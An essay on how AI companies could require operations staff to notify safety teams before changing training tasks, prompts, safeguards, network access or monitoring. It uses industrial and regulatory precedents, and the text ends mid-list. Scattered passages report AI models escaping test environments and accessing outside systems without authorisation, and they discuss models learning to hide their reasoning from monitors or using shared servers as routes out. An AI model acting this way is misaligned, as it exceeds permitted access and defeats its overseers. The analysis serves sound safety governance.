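# Pre-change notification duties between operations staff and AI safety teams

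## What a pre-change notification duty is

A pre-change notification duty is a rule inside an organisation that requires the people who run a system to tell an independent safety team about a change before they make it. Stricter versions require them to ask for the team's view or wait for its agreement. AI companies have reason to want such a rule because their staff constantly edit training tasks, rewrite models' instructions, open network connections, and switch off filters for tests. Any of these changes can invalidate an earlier finding that the system was safe enough, and the engineer making the change often cannot see why. A well-documented case of the same problem occurred at a chemical plant in 1974.

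### The bypass at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked the Nypro works at Flixborough, England, killing 28 people and injuring 36 others on the site. The plant made an ingredient of nylon by running hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in series. In late March, staff had found a leaking crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. Managers and engineers met the next morning and decided to remove that reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. Hansard (1975) records that the government told Parliament the pipe was a temporary installation.

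*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, describes what happened next. The openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width would carry the flow and hold the pressure. But the two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and it hung between two flexible joints called bellows. Pressure in such a pipe produces a twisting force that bellows cannot safely take, and nobody calculated that force. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which gave clear instructions not to use two bellows out of line without proper support. The team then tested the assembly for leaks, but at a pressure too low to open the plant's safety valves. The section was running by 1 April, and the assembly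 held for two months.

The inquiry found nothing to suggest that the original plant carried an unacceptable risk. It blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It found that no one had knowingly taken a chance with safety. They had overlooked the danger because they wanted to resume production, and those at the meeting saw the connection as a routine plumbing job. The post of works engineer was vacant, an electrical engineer was standing in, and the site had no mechanical engineer senior enough to insist on anything. An outside engineer whom staff could have telephoned told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before any restart. That would have kept the plant shut for several days. The inquiry thought, but was not certain, that someone would have noticed at least some of the pipe's faults in that time.

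The simplest argument for a notification duty is that someone with the right training, outside the rush, hears of the change while there is still time to stop it. Flixborough also shows how such a duty can fail. If Nypro had told its staff to report dangerous modifications, they would probably have reported nothing, because none of them saw the pipe as a technical problem. So the trigger for a notice has to be something other than the changer's own sense of danger. Someone competent also has to read the notice. Nypro had a safety and training manager, whom the inquiry thought able and enthusiastic, but his place in the management was unclear and his system dealt with normal hazards. One engineer had sketched proper supports for the pipe, but nobody built them and he did not press the point.

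The inquiry recommended that a competent person inspect and test pressure systems holding hazardous materials after any significant modification and before they went back into use. The process industries now call the review of changes before they are made "management of change". Mundy writes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that this idea was not widely appreciated in 1974.

### Why a finding of safety goes out of date

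A safety assessment is a documented finding that a system was safe enough when someone examined it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for the same conclusion, and it too covers only the system as examined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". If the system or its context changes, the conclusion may still be true, and some changes make a system safer, but nobody has shown that the current system is safe enough in its current context.

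OpenAI made a related point in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that security gaps often come from human error, from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", or from a lack of security context in the person making the change. Flixborough fits the second cause rather well. Staff had diluted small leaks with cooling water. This seemed harmless, but the water contained nitrates that corroded the reactor's steel, causing the crack that led to the bypass months later.

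However, OpenAI made the remark about production systems in general, not as its diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident. Instead of notification, it recommended that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own systems, to check that the essential protections still hold. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a notification duty, because people may not need to foresee the effect of a change if a machine can measure it.

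Notice before a change can let the safety team prevent a gap, while a test of the live system finds it only once it is open. OpenAI warned that attackers using groups of agents may exploit a lapse rapidly. A test also covers only the protections that somebody thought to specify. But a reviewer who reads each notice alone may miss a dangerous combination, just as the engineers did. Notices help with combinations only if one team receives them all, keeps them, and compares new ones with old ones. A company would do well to use both notices and tests if it has the resources.

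### The parties and the strength of the duty

A pre-change notification duty requires operations staff to send a safety team a pre-change notice, stating what will change and why, before the change takes effect. Operations staff are the training, infrastructure, evaluation and product engineers who run and change systems. The safety team consists of staff who assess risk and do not answer to the manager whose change they are reviewing. A teammate who checks new code for errors therefore does not count as the safety team.

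In its weakest form, the duty requires operations staff to notify the safety team before a change, and they may then go ahead. Suppose an engineer plans to let test environments download software packages through a new internal server. She tells the safety team on Monday and makes the change on Wednesday. The team cannot delay the change, but it can ask a question, repeat a test, or record that last month's assessment no longer describes the system.

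Consultation requires more than notification, because operations staff must seek the safety team's view and consider it, though they still make the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, works in roughly this way at a higher level. It assesses the capabilities of the most advanced models and the adequacy of their safeguards, and OpenAI describes its output as recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. The parallel is loose because the group's role, as described, is to judge models and safeguards, not each engineer's edit.

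Under a duty of approval, operations staff must wait until the safety team agrees to a change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a similar process. In April 2026 it froze, for roughly a month, all changes to the tasks it uses in one kind of training, because new tasks were arriving faster than its systems could vet them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in the production mix for faults such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Every repaired task then needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. Anthropic did not say who issues the certificates, so the case does not show that an independent team must approve changes.

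### What can change in an AI company

The change at Flixborough was a piece of steel that anyone could go and see, but most changes to an AI system are edits to files and settings. These edits affect eight kinds of component.

- Training data is the material a model learns from. An RL environment is a task, with tools and a scoring rule, on which a model learns by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning (RL).
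- Training code is the software that runs the learning process and determines what feeds into it.
- A model checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Staff can go back to an older copy or put a newer one into service.
- A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a released model.
- Safeguards are the controls around a model, such as classifiers that block requests for malicious code.
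- Tool and network access determines which programs a model can run and which computers it can reach.
- Monitoring is the watch, largely automated, that a company keeps on what its models do.
- An evaluation set-up is a test together with its prompt, its settings and its sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model works.

Only the first three involve making the model itself. A duty that covered only new or retrained models would miss the other five, where an edit can take minutes and change none of the model's parameters.

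Such edits can greatly affect a model's behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure outside the scope of its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could drop to less than one per cent of its baseline level when the model ran with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the lighter, generic prompts that researchers use. The experiments changed the prompt and harness together, so they do not show how much the prompt contributed. Still, an engineer who shortens a system prompt to save money could easily think that only the wording has changed.

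In a less dramatic example, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The company works hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. While tracing the fault to several misconfigurations, it found other problems caused by messy code that had accumulated over time. This history is quite close to the causes OpenAI lists.

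Monitoring can lapse without anyone changing it if work moves somewhere it doesn't cover. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. An engineer who gives a model tools in an unmonitored run changes the access settings and, in effect, the monitoring coverage.

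Evaluation set-ups combine several of these components, which can contradict each other. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. An outside partner ran that environment. A duty on a company's own operations staff would not have applied to the people who controlled the setting unless the company had also written it into its agreement with the partner.

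### How it differs from incident reporting and pre-release review

Most large developers already have a similar procedure in incident reporting, but it begins only after something has happened or someone suspects that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a typical sequence in which staff, users or automated monitors detect a possible incident, a team judges how serious it is, investigators look for the root cause, and the company works out whether the law requires it to tell anyone outside. Staff send a pre-change notice when they intend to make a change, so it comes earlier and is much less certain to involve a real problem. Most notices will concern harmless changes, but the safety team still has to read them.

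A pre-release review examines a model once, and it can miss problems even if nothing changes afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access as a result. Anthropic likewise wrote that pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its own incidents. A notification duty would not have fixed either review, because notice of later changes helps keep a finding up to date but does not correct one that was wrong from the start.

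Even if the finding was correct, someone has to learn when it no longer is. When OpenAI judges a model's risk acceptable, it records why, along with the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Some of those conditions may arise outside the company, such as a new method of attack. Others may result from routine work by the company's own engineers, who need to tell the people who keep the list of conditions.

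## Deciding which changes must be reported

A company can write a trigger that does not depend on an engineer's own sense of danger in four main ways. It can require a notice for everything except like-for-like replacements, list the types of change that need one, ask whether a change affects the safety assessment, or set a number above which a change counts. Between them, US chemical plants and nuclear power stations have used all four. Their experience includes a very expensive dispute over a change for which the operator had done its own screening, the quick first test of whether a change needs a notice or a fuller review.

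### Everything except like-for-like replacement

The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), wrote the best-known rule of this kind. Its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) set out procedures for preventing chemical accidents or limiting their effects. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to any process involving a listed chemical above a set quantity, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It exempts retail sites, oil and gas wells, remote facilities where nobody normally works, and some stored fuels.

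One paragraph of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), deals with management of change. The employer must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which means "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A fitter who swaps a worn valve for another that meets the same specification can simply do it. For any other change, the procedures must make sure that someone addresses five points beforehand:

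- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- how long the change needs to last
- who has to authorise it.

The Flixborough pipe would not have qualified for the exemption, because it replaced a reactor and was narrower than the openings it joined. Nypro would have had to write down a technical basis for the change, and nobody had one for hanging a bent pipe between two bellows. The rule also requires the employer to tell and train the affected workers before restarting the process and to update the plant's safety records. But the employer decides who authorises a change, and that person does not have to be independent.

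The great advantage of this test is that nobody has to judge how dangerous a change is, but the test relies on a good specification. Suppose a company specifies a model only by its benchmark scores, and an engineer replaces one checkpoint with another that scores slightly higher. The new checkpoint satisfies the specification, even though it may behave quite differently when given tools.

The test can also miss changes that involve no equipment, such as changes in staffing. *Does OSHA management of change matter if I don't run a refinery*, by the US law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget revisions need the same review. Nypro had no works engineer when it designed the bypass, though few engineers would think of a vacancy as a change to the plant. An AI company also changes its safeguards, without editing any files,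 when it halves the number of people who read its monitoring alerts.

### A list of named changes

A list of reportable changes is the easiest test to apply and to check. An engineer looks up her change and sends a notice if it is on the list. In an AI company, software can often do this lookup, for example by flagging any edit to the file that controls network access.

US nuclear regulation has such a list. Every reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set limits and operating conditions for the plant. The operator cannot change any of them without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however harmless the change seems.

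A list covers only what its writers thought of. It goes out of date quickly in a field where staff invent new kinds of component every few months, and it encourages people to read it literally. If the list includes "internet access", an engineer can reasonably conclude that a connection to an internal server is exempt, even if that server connects to the internet. Entries can also be too broad. "Any edit to a system prompt" covers both removing a safety instruction and correcting a spelling mistake, and a safety team that receives hundreds of notices about spelling will stop reading them carefully.

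### Effect on the safety assessment

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the NRC's rule on changes to reactors, operators must assess whether a proposed change would affect what the plant's final safety analysis report established. This report describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer, and the calculations showing that its equipment would withstand them. The operator has to keep the report up to date.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (what a piece of equipment is meant to do), a method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will perform it. These three criteria make up the screening test. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which develops policy for the industry, reasoned that a change meeting none of them could not need the regulator's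 approval, so a plant should screen it out and spend no more effort on it.

If a change does affect one of them, the operator has to answer eight questions in writing. In plain words, would the change:

1. make an accident that the report has analysed noticeably more frequent?
2. make an analysed malfunction of important safety equipment noticeably more likely?
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident noticeably worse?
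4. make the consequences of an analysed malfunction noticeably worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report has not analysed?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report has not analysed?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that keeps radioactive material in?
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the report relied?

"Noticeably" here stands for the rule's phrase "more than a minimal increase". If any answer is yes, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and receive it before making the change. The NRC then announces the application, gives the public a chance to request a hearing, and has its staff write a safety evaluation. If every answer is no and the technical specifications stay the same, the operator may make the change. It keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

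A yes means only that someone outside the plant has to look at the change, which may still be safe. Screening keeps the number of these changes small. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), plants carry out about 475 screenings per reactor per year, or roughly nine a week, and only about five full evaluations. A large AI developer probably makes far more changes than that, so it needs an even quicker first test.

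The effect test suits AI systems in principle, because it covers any type of change that undermines the assessment. The question about methods of calculation is especially worth copying. If a company replaces the model that grades its safety tests, the tested model stays the same, but its old and new scores may no longer be comparable.

However, the test needs a detailed assessment to compare the change with. If a company's assessment says only that the model "poses acceptable risk in internal use", an engineer can't tell which facts it depends on. The wording of the questions also causes disagreement. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that plants and NRC staff differed over how to apply the then 35-year-old rule. The commission rewrote it in 1999, and NEI credited the new version with letting plants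 make changes of minimal safety impact without asking first. But plants and NRC staff had to decide what "minimal" meant, and an NRC inspector later told the Inspector General that the rule should give a specific value.

### A numerical threshold

Draft industry guidance included such a value (NEI, 2011). An increase in the radiation dose from an accident could count as minimal if it was no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the limit. If the limit is 100 units and the calculated dose is 40, the gap is 60, so a change may add at most 6 units.

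Numerical answers are easier to compare and harder to fudge. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rely on them more, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes. The proposal would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. It would also let them change some calculation methods without asking the NRC, provided they had an acceptable programme for verifying the new methods.

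AI companies are not in a good position to copy reporting thresholds based on radiation dose. A dose calculation rests on established physics, but nobody has an equally trusted way to calculate how likely a model is to misuse a new tool. Companies can set a threshold on a behavioural test score, but it works only if the engineer knows her change could move the score and someone runs the test before the change takes effect. OpenAI's experiments with different prompts and harnesses suggest that a small edit can change a score by a very large factor. Numerical thresholds are more useful for quantities that are simple to count, such as the number of machines a model can reach or the share of its runs that someone monitors.

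### San Onofre

The San Onofre nuclear power station in California shows how much can depend on a screening decision. Its owner, Southern California Edison, needed to replace the steam generators in two reactors. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot water from the reactor, boiling the water around them. The tubes also help contain radioactive material. Edison ordered the new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and expected the project to cost about $680 million.

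In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it intended to make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59, without a licence amendment for the generators themselves. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, compared with 9,350 in the old ones, and weighed 23.6 tons more. In the NRC staff's own study, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) rejected some press accounts' description of the change as a like-for-like replacement and noted that Edison had not treated it as one either. Edison had screened the change and concluded in a written evaluation that no amendment was necessary. This was normal practice. The Inspector General counted 53 plants that had replaced their steam generators under the rule since 1989, and six that had done so after an amendment.

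The new generators entered service in 2010 and 2011. On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube began to leak in the second reactor to be refitted, and Edison shut the reactor down. The estimated radiation dose to the public was a tiny fraction of the annual limit, but inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. The other reactor, already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would close both permanently.

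The argument since then has been over whether the screening was at fault. Edison had picked out three matters for full evaluation, all of them changes to methods of calculation. It answered "N/A" to the seven questions about physical effects and "no" to the question about methods. The Inspector General compared the screening with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes of method that Edison had not listed. Two NRC specialists who reviewed the documents for the Inspector General found many of the conclusions unsupported, though one could not tell from the file whether Edison had needed an amendment.

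A retired NRC regional administrator went further, calling the generators "basically unlicensable". He thought an amendment would have led reviewers to ask why Edison accepted a steam fraction of 95 per cent in part of the flow when no other plant exceeded 90. His former deputy, also retired, believed in hindsight that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would have refused the design.

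Dapas and colleagues defended the screening, arguing that it had no bearing on the cause. A design error made conditions inside the generators harsher than anyone expected. Nobody had recognised the error, so nobody could have taken it into account when answering the eight questions. They wrote that the screening rule "is not a process for verifying design adequacy". A separate rule on design control requires people other than the original designers to check the work, and the NRC found that Edison had committed a significant violation of that rule. It recorded only a minor violation for the screening, because Edison had not adequately explained why it could switch from one stress-analysis program to another.

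The NRC never gave a final ruling. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned it to make Edison apply for an amendment, but in July 2015 the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* dismissed the request as moot because the reactors could no longer operate.

Both sides have a point. Dapas and colleagues are right that eight questions could not reveal an error that the people answering them did not know about. But screening also decides who else sees a change, and a yes would have sent the design to reviewers with no stake in it. It is much less certain that those reviewers would have found the fault, since the two officials spoke after the leak, when the steam fraction looked like an obvious question. Still, the case is a good reason not to rely on an effect test alone for the largest changes. The former regional administrator suggested always requiring an amendment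 for a major component of the reactor's cooling system, which would add a list of named changes to the effect test.

### When the person making the change does the screening

In all these schemes, the people who want to make the change usually make the first decision about whether it must be reported. They know the most about it, but they also have a deadline. Friends of the Earth told the NRC that Edison's specification had required the supplier to justify replacing the generators without prior approval. If so, the supplier had a reason to conclude that approval wasn't needed even before anyone screened the design.

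Dapas and colleagues saw nothing wrong with designing a change to avoid the need for approval, since a change that truly passes the eight questions leaves the public just as well protected. Industry guidance also suggests redesign as an option when a change would otherwise need approval. This is fair, and it can lead to safer designs. An AI engineer who drops a risky network connection to avoid writing a notice has done what the safety team would want. But the argument fails when the answers to the questions are wrong, and the people who benefit from a "no" answer are the least likely to notice the error. They can miss it without being dishonest. NRC investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately withheld information.

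Plants and regulators have tried several remedies. San Onofre had a Nuclear Oversight Board to review the written evaluations, but the board reported to the plant's management. Every three years, NRC inspectors review 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the plant has screened out. At the usual rate of screening, those 12 to 25 changes are less than 2 per cent of what even a single reactor screens out in three years. The inspectors usually arrive after the plant has made the change, and the rule does not require the plant to record why it screened a change out.

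San Onofre's own inspection illustrates the limits. In 2009 a team of three examined the generator file as one of 35 items and found nothing wrong. The lead inspector for the file had come straight from college, was on about his second inspection of this type, and spent two or three days on it. After the closure, the NRC left the rule and inspection hours unchanged but planned better training and clearer guidance. It also worked on procedures to flag major modifications for expert review before a plant operates with them. These procedures seem the most useful of the changes because they do not depend on the operator's answers.

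An AI company can separate the facts from the judgement more easily than a power station can. The engineer describes what she will alter, software compares the edit with a list of named changes, and a member of the safety team decides any question about the assessment. The safety team should also read a random sample of unreported changes, which it can draw from the company's record of edits without relying on engineers to fill in a form.

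### When small changes add up

Changes that each pass a test can together produce a system that nobody would have approved as a whole. The 10 per cent threshold, for example, lets each change use up to a tenth of the remaining gap between the dose and the limit. With a limit of 100 units and a dose of 40, the first change may add 6 units, which leaves a gap of 54, and the second may add 5.4. If each change uses its full allowance, seven of them use more than half of the original gap, even though every one counts as minimal.

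The problem comes from measuring each change against the system as the previous change left it. Operators do this under 10 CFR 50.59 because they must treat the safety report as already including the results of earlier evaluations. This keeps the comparison accurate, but the starting point moves with each change. A company can prevent this by measuring from the last full assessment, so that all later changes share one allowance. In the example, those changes could add up to 6 units in total, and anything beyond that would trigger a review.

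This works only if someone keeps the assessment current and reviews the changes together. Requiring records achieves little unless reading them is someone's main job. At San Onofre, NRC staff noticed that the safety report omitted many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. The NRC could have caught such gaps, because operators send it an updated report every two years and its project managers have 90 days to review each one. The Inspector General checked 21 recent updates and found that the managers had reviewed five on time and nine over a year after receiving them. Two managers said the reviews were a low priority.

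The chemical industry's rule goes further. At least every five years, a team that includes someone with experience of the process must update the hazard analysis for the whole process and confirm that it matches how the plant now runs. The employer must also certify every year that its operating procedures are current. Five years would be far too long for an AI system, since OpenAI warns that unrelated changes can open gaps over days or weeks. A sensible interval might be a month, or a fixed number of reported changes if that comes sooner. No published evidence establishes the right interval, so a company would have to start with a guess and shorten it if its reviews kept finding surprises.

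### One change, four tests

Suppose a company trains a coding model to repair broken software in an RL environment. The model works in a sandbox with no network connection, and each task comes with the software packages it needs. Keeping these packages up to date is tedious, so an engineer decides to let the environment fetch them from an internal server that several other teams also use. She considers this change routine because the model will get the same packages as before.

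The change deserves a notice because the sandbox is no longer isolated. During training, the model may use the server in ways nobody intended, such as storing an answer for a later attempt to fetch. Whether each test catches the change depends on what the company wrote down beforehand.

| Test | Catches the change if | Misses the change if |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like replacement | the specification says that the sandbox has no network connection | the specification only lists the packages that the model needs |
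| Named list | the list includes any new network connection | the list mentions only internet access |
| Effect on the safety assessment | the assessment says that it relies on isolation, and the engineer reads it | the assessment takes isolation for granted |
| Numerical threshold | the company counts the machines that the model can reach, and the limit is zero | the company tracks only test scores, which the change has not yet affected |

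The named list is the most reliable here because the engineer only has to know that she is adding a connection. The effect test could work better in a case that nobody had foreseen, but to apply it here she would have to find the assessment, recognise that "the model cannot communicate between attempts" depends on the model having no network, and see that the package server is a means of communication. A member of the safety team would see this more easily. The numerical threshold works only when it is so simple that it amounts to an entry on the list.

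Now suppose the company approves the connection because the model can only download from the server. Three weeks later, another team allows uploads so that engineers can share their own packages. Then the infrastructure team connects the server to the public internet so that it can collect updates automatically. Neither team has touched an RL environment, and both may be unaware that a model in training uses the server. But the model may now have somewhere to leave files and a route out of the company's network. A list of reportable changes that covers only models and training would miss both changes. To catch them, the company needs to record which systems depend on the server and treat a change to a shared component as a change to everything that uses it.

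### A screening list for AI changes

Some of the questions below cover specific changes, which software can often detect, while others cover the safety assessment and need a person to answer them. If the answer to any question is "yes" or "I don't know", the engineer sends a pre-change notice. The only exemption is an exact replacement with the same version, settings and access. Developers' own policies may also require a new review of a released model, and some laws require a report to a regulator. Those duties can apply even if every answer here is "no".

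1. Does the change give a model a new tool, network connection, password or permission, or relax a limit on one it already has?
2. Does it switch off, weaken or bypass a safeguard or a monitor, even briefly or for a test?
3. Does it move a model's work to a place that the existing monitoring does not cover, or reduce the number of people who respond to alerts?
4. Does it add or alter a training task, its scoring rule, or the code that determines what the model learns from?
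5. Does it put a different checkpoint into service, or alter the system prompt or harness of a model already in service? A company can exempt spelling corrections if software confirms that nothing else has changed.
6. Does it alter the prompt, settings, sandbox or grader of a test whose results support a current safety assessment?
7. Does it alter a component that another team's models, tests or safeguards also use?
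8. Does it make any statement in the current safety assessment untrue, or remove something on which a statement relies? The person answering should name the statement.
9. Could it allow a kind of failure that the assessment did not consider?
10. Is it a temporary change that has passed its planned end date, or that has no end date and no named person to reverse it?
11. Taken together with the other changes since the last full assessment, would it give a yes to any question above?

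## Choosing between notice, consultation and approval

An engineer who answers yes to a question on the screening list must notify the safety team. Whether she must also consult the team or wait for its approval, and how far ahead she must send the notice, should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether staff could reverse it, how soon they would notice it, and what problems a delay would cause. If every change needed approval, harmless changes would wait behind a few dangerous ones, but if none did, the safety team would sometimes learn of a mistake only after the damage was done.

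### What waiting adds

Staff can easily overestimate how reversible a change is. An engineer can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but this doesn't undo the effects of answers the model gave in the meantime. Staff will be reluctant to return to an earlier checkpoint because they would lose the training done since then. And if a model has copied files to a machine outside the company, the company can't retrieve them by changing its settings.

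Staff also have to notice the harm before they can reverse the change, and noticing it took most of a year at San Onofre. A model that has learned to hide its reasoning might never set off an alarm, because it would look better than before to a monitor that reads its reasoning.

A rough calculation can help choose between notice and approval. Suppose one in 100 changes of some type is faulty, and each fault does $20,000 of damage a day until someone reverses it. The safety team takes two days to read a notice and spots half the faults. If engineers wait for the team's answer, they avoid two days of damage in one change out of 200, which is worth $200 per change on average. If a two-day delay costs more than that, notice is the better choice, because the team will still catch the same faults, only slightly later. If each fault instead did $10 million of irreversible damage immediately, waiting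 would be worth $50,000 per change.

These figures are invented, and an AI company could not supply reliable ones for its most serious risks. But the calculation does show that approval, unlike notice alone, protects against harm that happens before the safety team could reply. A company should therefore require approval where that harm could be severe and permanent, or where nobody would detect it in time.

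Consultation is useful when the safety team knows something that operations staff need, but operations staff are better placed to make the final choice. For example, an engineer redesigning a test's scoring may have six workable options, and the safety team may know that two of them would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. She should ask early, while her design is still easy to change. However, a team with a deadline can ask for advice and then ignore it, so consultation is a poor choice for anything irreversible.

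### Four routes for drug manufacturers

US drug manufacturers have had a graded duty to report changes for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine based on a new drug application (NDA), which describes how the company makes, tests and labels it. A federal regulation, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70), requires the company to tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in that application. The reporting procedure depends mainly on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

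- **Prior approval** applies where this potential is "substantial". A company needs it to add, remove or replace a step in the process that keeps a drug sterile.
- **Notice 30 days ahead** applies where the potential is moderate. The maker of certain protein drugs can use this route to install equipment of a different design, if the process itself stays the same.
- **Notice on implementation** lets the company distribute the drug as soon as the FDA receives the notice. A company can strengthen a warning on most parts of the label in this way.
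- **An annual report** is enough where the potential is minimal, as when a company replaces a machine with one of the same design and operating principles.

The 30-day route is stronger than plain notice because the FDA can stop distribution during that time by telling the company that the change needs approval or that information is missing. If the FDA doesn't respond, the company may go ahead, although the FDA can still reject the change later and order it to stop distributing the drug. An AI company could copy this for changes that are easy to reverse. A backlog in the safety team would then not delay the engineers, but it would also let changes through unread.

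The rule also treats tightening a control differently from relaxing it. A manufacturer that adds a quality test can distribute the drug as soon as the FDA has the notice. If it deletes a test, it must normally wait at least 30 days, even if the deletion is meant to match an official drug standard. The same distinction works for most AI safeguards, since a company wants its staff to be able to switch on a filter immediately but to wait before switching one off. It doesn't work for training, where an engineer might penalise a model for alarming reasoning and call this a new safeguard, even though the penalty could teach the model to hide that reasoning.

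All the waiting periods apply to distributing the drug, so the company can alter its factory and test the product while the FDA reads the file. Similarly, an engineer can write and test a new system prompt while her notice is pending, because no user sees it yet. But a model can misuse a tool or a network connection during training, long before release, so the waiting period for a training change has to end before the run starts.

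Manufacturers can ask for a faster review on public health grounds, or if delay would cause them extraordinary hardship, but they still need approval. This seems the right way to treat the cost of delay in an AI company too. If a large training run is idle at great expense, the safety team should move the run's notice to the front of the queue, but the expense has no bearing on whether the change is dangerous.

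The scheme has the same weakness as the nuclear industry's screening, because the manufacturer first decides which route a change takes. If the manufacturer wrongly leaves a risky change for the annual report, the FDA may not learn of it for many months. An AI company can avoid most of that delay by having software log minor changes as they happen, so the safety team can check any of them the same day.

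### The 30-day notice that the SEC dropped

In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), a much less graded duty for the computer systems of stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues. A firm would have had to notify the SEC in writing at least 30 days before any planned "material" change, describing the change and giving its expected start and end dates. In urgent circumstances it could have given notice later, even by telephone, if it confirmed any spoken notice in writing within 24 hours.

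The SEC defined a material change broadly, as anything that materially affected a system's capacity, resilience, availability or security, along with materially new technology and services. One of its examples was a reconfiguration that changed throughput or storage by more than 5 per cent.

Many commenters objected to the burden. One argued that the SEC had badly underestimated the number of changes, and that the rule might require notice of as many as 60 a week, rather than the roughly 60 a year the SEC had expected. Commenters also feared that, under the proposal's separate rules on telling an exchange's members about system failures, members would receive so many messages that they would stop paying attention to the serious ones.

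JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* explains that the SEC dropped the 30-day requirement and instead required quarterly reports in the rule it adopted in 2014. According to the text on FindLaw, each report is due within 30 days of the end of a quarter and covers completed, ongoing and planned material changes during the previous, current and next quarters. The firm sets its own reasonable criteria for what is material. It must promptly send a correction if it later finds a material error or omission in a report.

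The objection about numbers was strong. If a single firm made 60 such changes a week and a reader spent half an hour on each notice, that firm's notices alone would take 30 hours a week. A regulator that oversees dozens of firms could not keep up. However, the commenter's figure depended on the SEC's definition, and the SEC could have kept the 30-day requirement for a shorter list of serious changes. An internal safety team is also better placed than a regulator, because it watches only one company and can use software to sort the notices.

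A fixed one-month wait would also have delayed improvements too minor to count as urgent, and staff might have saved up small changes for one big release, which is harder to check and reverse.

The quarterly report gives the least warning of the fastest changes. If a firm plans in April to replace a system in September, the SEC should hear of it by 30 April, months ahead. If the firm thinks of a change on 5 May and makes it on 20 May, the SEC may not hear of it until 30 July. The Flixborough bypass was also a fast change, in use within days of the decision to build it. Even so, a quarterly report would have arrived by the end of April, a month before the explosion, if Nypro had classed the pipework as a material change. A late report can still help if the harm takes time to occur and someone reads the report critically.

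AI companies change their systems too often to give 30 days' notice of every change, and a quarterly report would be close to useless for edits that take minutes. They could reasonably copy the forward schedule on a shorter cycle. If each operations team listed its planned changes every week, the safety team could pick out the difficult ones and ask about them before anyone sent a formal notice.

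### Approval in advance for a range of changes

Some changes are risky enough to need approval but too frequent for a reviewer to approve one at a time. Makers of AI medical devices face this problem when they retrain a model on new patient data. The FDA addresses it by reviewing a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each.

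FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, and the FDA (2025) kept them when it reissued the guidance:

- a description of a limited number of specific changes, including the performance each should achieve and how often the manufacturer expects to make updates
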